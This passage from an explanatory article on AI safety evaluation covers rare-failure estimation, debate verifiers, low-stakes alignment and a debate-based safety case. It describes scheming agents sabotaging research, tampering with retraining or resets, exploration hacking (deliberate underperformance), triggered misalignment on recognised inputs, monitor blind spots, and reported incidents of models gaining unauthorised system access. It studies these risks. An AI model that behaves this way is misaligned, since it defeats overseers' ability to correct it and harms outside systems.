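The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when g is zero. The exponent α controls the balance between penalties for underestimates and overestimates. If ε is negligible, a tenfold underestimate gets the same penalty as a tenfold overestimate when α is 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty when α is 2. The rule is "proper", meaning that people minimise their expected penalty by reporting their honest estimate. A further scaling makes the penalty for a given relative error about the same for rare and common events.

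Parulekar and Liu also developed a new estimation method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one case in ten passes the first of six thresholds, and one in ten of the remaining cases passes each later threshold, one in a million passes all six. Their method applies such thresholds to the model's internal activations, gradually moving them toward activations that produce the target token.

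They compared the new method with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same small models. Methods that searched for inputs often returned zero. With α at 1.5, the new method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombination of activations on the two-layer model. With α at 2, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate. The best method therefore depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

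### From the largest observed risks to the worst of many inputs

A system's failure probability may vary greatly between inputs, and the worst input in a million is probably worse than any in a test of 1,000. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, offers a way to estimate how much worse. Jones, Tong and colleagues applied it to harmful requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

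They first measure the failure probability on each test input, then fit a straight line to the ten largest values. If Q(n) is the failure probability that one input in n exceeds, the relation is

−log(−log Q(n)) = c + d · log n

where c and d come from the fit. Suppose Q is 10⁻⁶ for 100 inputs and 10⁻⁴ for 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the relation predicts that it will fall by another third with every tenfold increase in inputs. It would be 2.67 for 10,000 inputs, a probability of about 1 in 460, and 1.78 for 100,000 inputs, about 1 in 60.

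Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when the researchers extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the risks instead of only the ten largest. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. In most tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful reply, because measuring the chance of any harmful reply would have taken too many samples.

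The forecast assumes that the largest risks keep following the same line beyond the range of the test. This assumption can fail without warning. Suppose 1 request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model comply. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and the ten largest risks would not reveal it. But 100,000 requests have an 86% chance of including it. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test, and the experiments simulated attackers who did not adapt.

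Angell and colleagues make a forecast without assuming a shape for the tail. If a share F of inputs have a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1% of inputs exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new inputs will exceed it. The predictions agreed well with results on new wordings, but they had split the rewordings at random, so most of the underlying requests appeared in both the test set and the new set. This method also cannot estimate how far the worst new input will exceed the worst one in the test.

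### Applying the methods to wrongful acceptance

None of these studies tested verifiers, so the applications in this table are inferences from how the methods work. In each application, a failure occurs when a verifier accepts a claim the tester knows to be false.

| Method | Possible use with a verifier | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Make a copy of the prover more deceptive and weight each conversation by the ratio of the original prover's probabilities to the copy's | The copy neglects an argument that the original prover uses |
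| Iterative unalignment | Train a copy of the verifier to accept more often, using the probability it gives to the word "accept" as the signal | The copy learns to accept for only some of the reasons that mislead the original |
| Weighted ensembles | Pause the conversation between messages and copy the ones in which the verifier seems close to accepting | The verifier shows no sign of its mistake until the end |
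| Extreme-value forecasts | Measure the acceptance probability of many false claims and extrapolate from the ten largest | A rare type of claim does not follow the fitted line |

When the tester changes only the prover, the verifier's probabilities cancel out of the weights because the verifier behaves the same way in both versions of the conversation. The tester still needs the original prover's probability for every message, and companies may not disclose these probabilities. The tester could compare the resulting estimates using Parulekar and Liu's rule with α above 1.5, since an underestimate might lead someone to rely on an unsafe verifier.

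All four methods estimate the error rate for a specific prover, so the estimate can become useless if that prover changes its strategy. If a prover uses a successful argument once in a billion conversations and then learns to use it every time, the error rate rises to 100%, even if the original estimate of one in a billion was correct. The formula requires p(x), the probability that the prover produces output x, and nobody can supply this for a strategy the prover hasn't learned yet. Even when the new probabilities are known, reweighting the old samples works only if they include enough of the arguments the prover now uses most often.

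A very low estimate is still useful if there is a limit on how much the prover can change. The training penalty discussed earlier caps the increase in any output's probability at a factor of about 22,000, so an error rate of one in a billion could rise only to about 0.002%. This holds only if the original estimate is accurate, and a poor proposal would probably make that estimate too low.

The estimate also remains valid if the prover adapts its messages within a conversation, as long as it responds to the verifier's questions according to a fixed policy. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, calculate confidence bounds on the chance that a conversation leads to a catastrophic answer. One of their simulated attackers tends to move closer to its harmful goal after the model answers a question and to back away after a refusal. Because these rules are fixed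 in advance, the attacker's conversations have a definite distribution that the researchers can sample. If the prover also learns from one conversation to the next, the tester would have to treat the whole course of learning as a single sample and repeat it many times.

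## When an average-case guarantee is enough

Even an accurately estimated error rate is only an average, and whether that is enough depends on how much harm one error can do. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a day, each with an independent error probability of one in a million. It makes one error a day on average, and the chance of at least one error on any given day is 63%. If each error costs £100 to fix, a company might accept the expected cost of about £36,500 a year. If a single error does irreversible harm, the same system is unacceptable, because it is practically certain to make one within a year. To keep the chance of any error in a year below 1%, the error probability per decision would have to be below about one in 36 billion.

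### Low stakes and retraining

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation can be low-stakes only if, among other things, no AI system can corrupt its training or seize resources before retraining changes its behaviour. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do serious harm before anyone can correct the system.

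Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the result of one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to do worse than a well-aligned one by no more than a constant times

ρk√T

If ρ is £10, k is 100 and we ignore the constant, the bound is £1 million for a million decisions, or £1 each, and £10 million for a hundred million decisions, or 10p each. The average cost falls towards zero as the system runs longer. But if one decision can cost £1 billion, the bound gives no reassurance, because it is £100 trillion for a million decisions.

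Retraining keeps the average error rate low even when the inputs change unpredictably. Suppose a programming assistant answers 1,000 questions a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A new programming language appears, and the error rate jumps to 30%. If developers retrain the assistant every day, and each round halves the excess over 1%, the change causes about 580 extra errors in total. If they retrain it only every 30 days, the change causes about 17,400. Either total may be tolerable if each error costs £10.

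Standard training methods provably achieve a bound of this form for convex losses, which have no false minima. Neural network losses are not convex, but Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly, partly because whatever makes training difficult also limits the aligned model used for comparison.

The argument also depends on a training signal that identifies bad decisions. Without one, retraining cannot correct them, and Christiano warns that things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people do not understand, even if none matters much alone.

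### Errors that come all at once

A bound on the average does not restrict when the errors happen. A participant in the online discussion *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible* pointed out that a model whose total is 1,000 errors below its bound could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without breaking the bound. Another participant replied that one could ask 1,001 times, since at least one answer must be right. But someone would still have to recognise the right answer, and guaranteeing a majority of right answers would take 2,001 tries. This remedy also works only for answers that people can compare before acting on them.

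Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) observe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning algorithms with such guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. An algorithm that makes √T errors in T decisions makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in the first million. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, but its total number of errors grows tenfold.

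If any error is catastrophic, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding an error in each decision. With a 0.1% risk per decision, that chance is 37% over 1,000 decisions and about 0.005% over 10,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the system's total risk, not just its average risk, to approach that of a human mentor it can ask for help.

In the worst case, a system that asks a mentor for help less and less often has been proved nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Such a system can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, and if an action that the mentor considers right in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the idea to actions that permanently change the system's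 situation. The system acts alone when its situation resembles one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks.

The guarantee is only as good as the mentor. It also fails if a new situation looks nearly identical to a familiar one to the system but requires the opposite action, since the system may not ask the mentor for help.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive a research paper and reset the datacentre.

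Their argument has four main claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate training has come close to an equilibrium | Training brings diminishing returns, and the debaters are not avoiding better strategies | Nobody knows how to establish the second point reliably |
| At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases | A proof about the debate protocol and tests of the human judges | Unstable arguments and systematic human error |
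| In use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε | Debates continue during use, and developers keep retraining the agent on the results | Retraining comes after the error |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | Isolation of the agent, and an analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The isolation may fail |

The second claim requires a training game in which both debaters earn the most at equilibrium by answering honestly. This must hold for debaters with realistic computing power. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, where one debater gives probabilities instead of having to find the flaw.

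Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the real debate is compared with an imaginary one that explores every argument and counterargument and has judges assess every branch. A proof would have to show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers. Developers would also need evidence that the imaginary debate finds the truth, which it might not. A debater could define a word differently in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch would not notice. Researchers may also know from experience that a project is promising without being able to give a step-by-step argument for it.

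For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage is about one in nine million. If one bad action is enough, the chance is 63%.

A scheming agent's errors would not be independent. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows about 100 bad actions, so the agent could commit ten or more in one run and none in most of the others. The error rate therefore has to hold within each run. Buhl and colleagues rely on retraining to maintain that rate and on resetting the datacentre to stop the agent from coordinating sabotage across runs, though they acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset.

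They also give a version of the bound on total harm that allows for imperfect debate training:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term is the cost of errors that remain at equilibrium. If ρ is £10 and ε′ is 0.1%, it adds a penny per decision, however long the system runs.

In high-stakes use, the last claim fails by definition, because a few errors can cause unacceptable harm. The third fails too, because developers cannot wait for an error and then retrain. Even for low-stakes use, Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques.

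### Strategies that training never sees

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If a debater knows of a flaw in its opponent's argument but never mentions it, training cannot reinforce mentioning it, and the debater's reward may level off even though it could still improve. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids certain strategies during training to influence the result. An exploration guarantee is evidence that a model is not giving up substantial reward in this way.

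This is possible, though so far experimenters have had to build it in. Jang, Falck and colleagues fine-tuned models to underperform on chosen tasks in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and these models resisted reinforcement learning meant to restore their performance. Monitoring could detect them, and fine-tuning on examples of good performance quickly restored the hidden abilities.

Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for missed rewards. Developers could freeze Alice, the debater who argues for an answer, and train her opponent Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Bob was probably not holding back much. They could also sample many answers from a trusted model and measure how much better the best one is than the typical one, or train a model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. As with attacks on a frozen verifier, a search that finds nothing may have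 been too weak. For example, if a model could earn a reward by stating a secret password it knows, further training would be very unlikely to find the password by chance.

In the forum discussion of the UK AI Security Institute's paper, a commenter used the example of exploration hacking. A guarantee against every case of it would mean that the model reveals anything it knows that people can verify. The commenter thought this might be almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning an AI system, but that handling particular cases at limited levels of capability seemed feasible. A guarantee is also of little use if the judges reward wrong answers, because more exploration would then find more ways to mislead them.

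### Failures on inputs that a model recognises

Retraining handles a gradual change in the inputs better than a failure triggered by rare circumstances. For example, a model might write secure code except when it detects that it is working on a bank's live payment system, which happens once in ten million tasks. Its error rate would be one in ten million, but those errors would account for almost all the harm it can do. Ordinary tests would probably miss them, and if the model can distinguish tests from real work, even a test designed to imitate the bank's system may not expose them.

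Using another AI system to look for such inputs does not by itself solve the problem. An overseer that finds the dangerous inputs of 99.9% of the models it examines may still miss those of the one model a company deploys. Developers could train the overseer mainly on the deployed model, so that failing on this model would lower the overseer's average score. But they would need some way to discover that the overseer had missed something, and they might find out only after the miss had caused a disaster.

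AI companies now address this kind of failure in their risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its overall estimate of risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

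Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined this part of Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the conclusion may not hold for more capable models. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

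### Correction, containment and proof

One reply is that people can correct many failures before they do lasting damage. For reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would step in. If monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50. But if the first attempt does irreversible harm, the chance of catching it is only 10%. Anthropic therefore argues separately that irreversible harm is also likely to be prevented. Even for reversible threats, the calculation fails if the monitor has a blind spot that the model can use every time.

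Developers can also limit what a system is able to do, which lowers ρ and may turn a high-stakes use into a low-stakes one, but only if the limits hold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million found all four and no others of similar severity. Four in 481 million is a negligible average rate, but each incident affected a real system outside the test.

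In the UK AISI discussion, a member of the team called the low-stakes claim the weakest part of the safety case, because an agent might tamper with its own retraining or persuade people to relax its restrictions. For high-stakes use, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to the agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. A bad proposal that debate exposed would do no harm, but debate would have to work on the rare inputs where the agent misbehaves.

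Requiring a proof of each answer avoids this difficulty, because a sound verifier's error bound applies to rare inputs as well as common ones. Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, and the system gives a million answers a day. Even if all of them were wrong, the chance of accepting any in a year would be at most about 0.03%. However, such proofs need an exact specification, which most of a research agent's work lacks. The system also needs a safe alternative when the model fails to produce a proof. Waiting is an option for a company deciding whether to install a program, but not for a self-driving car in traffic.
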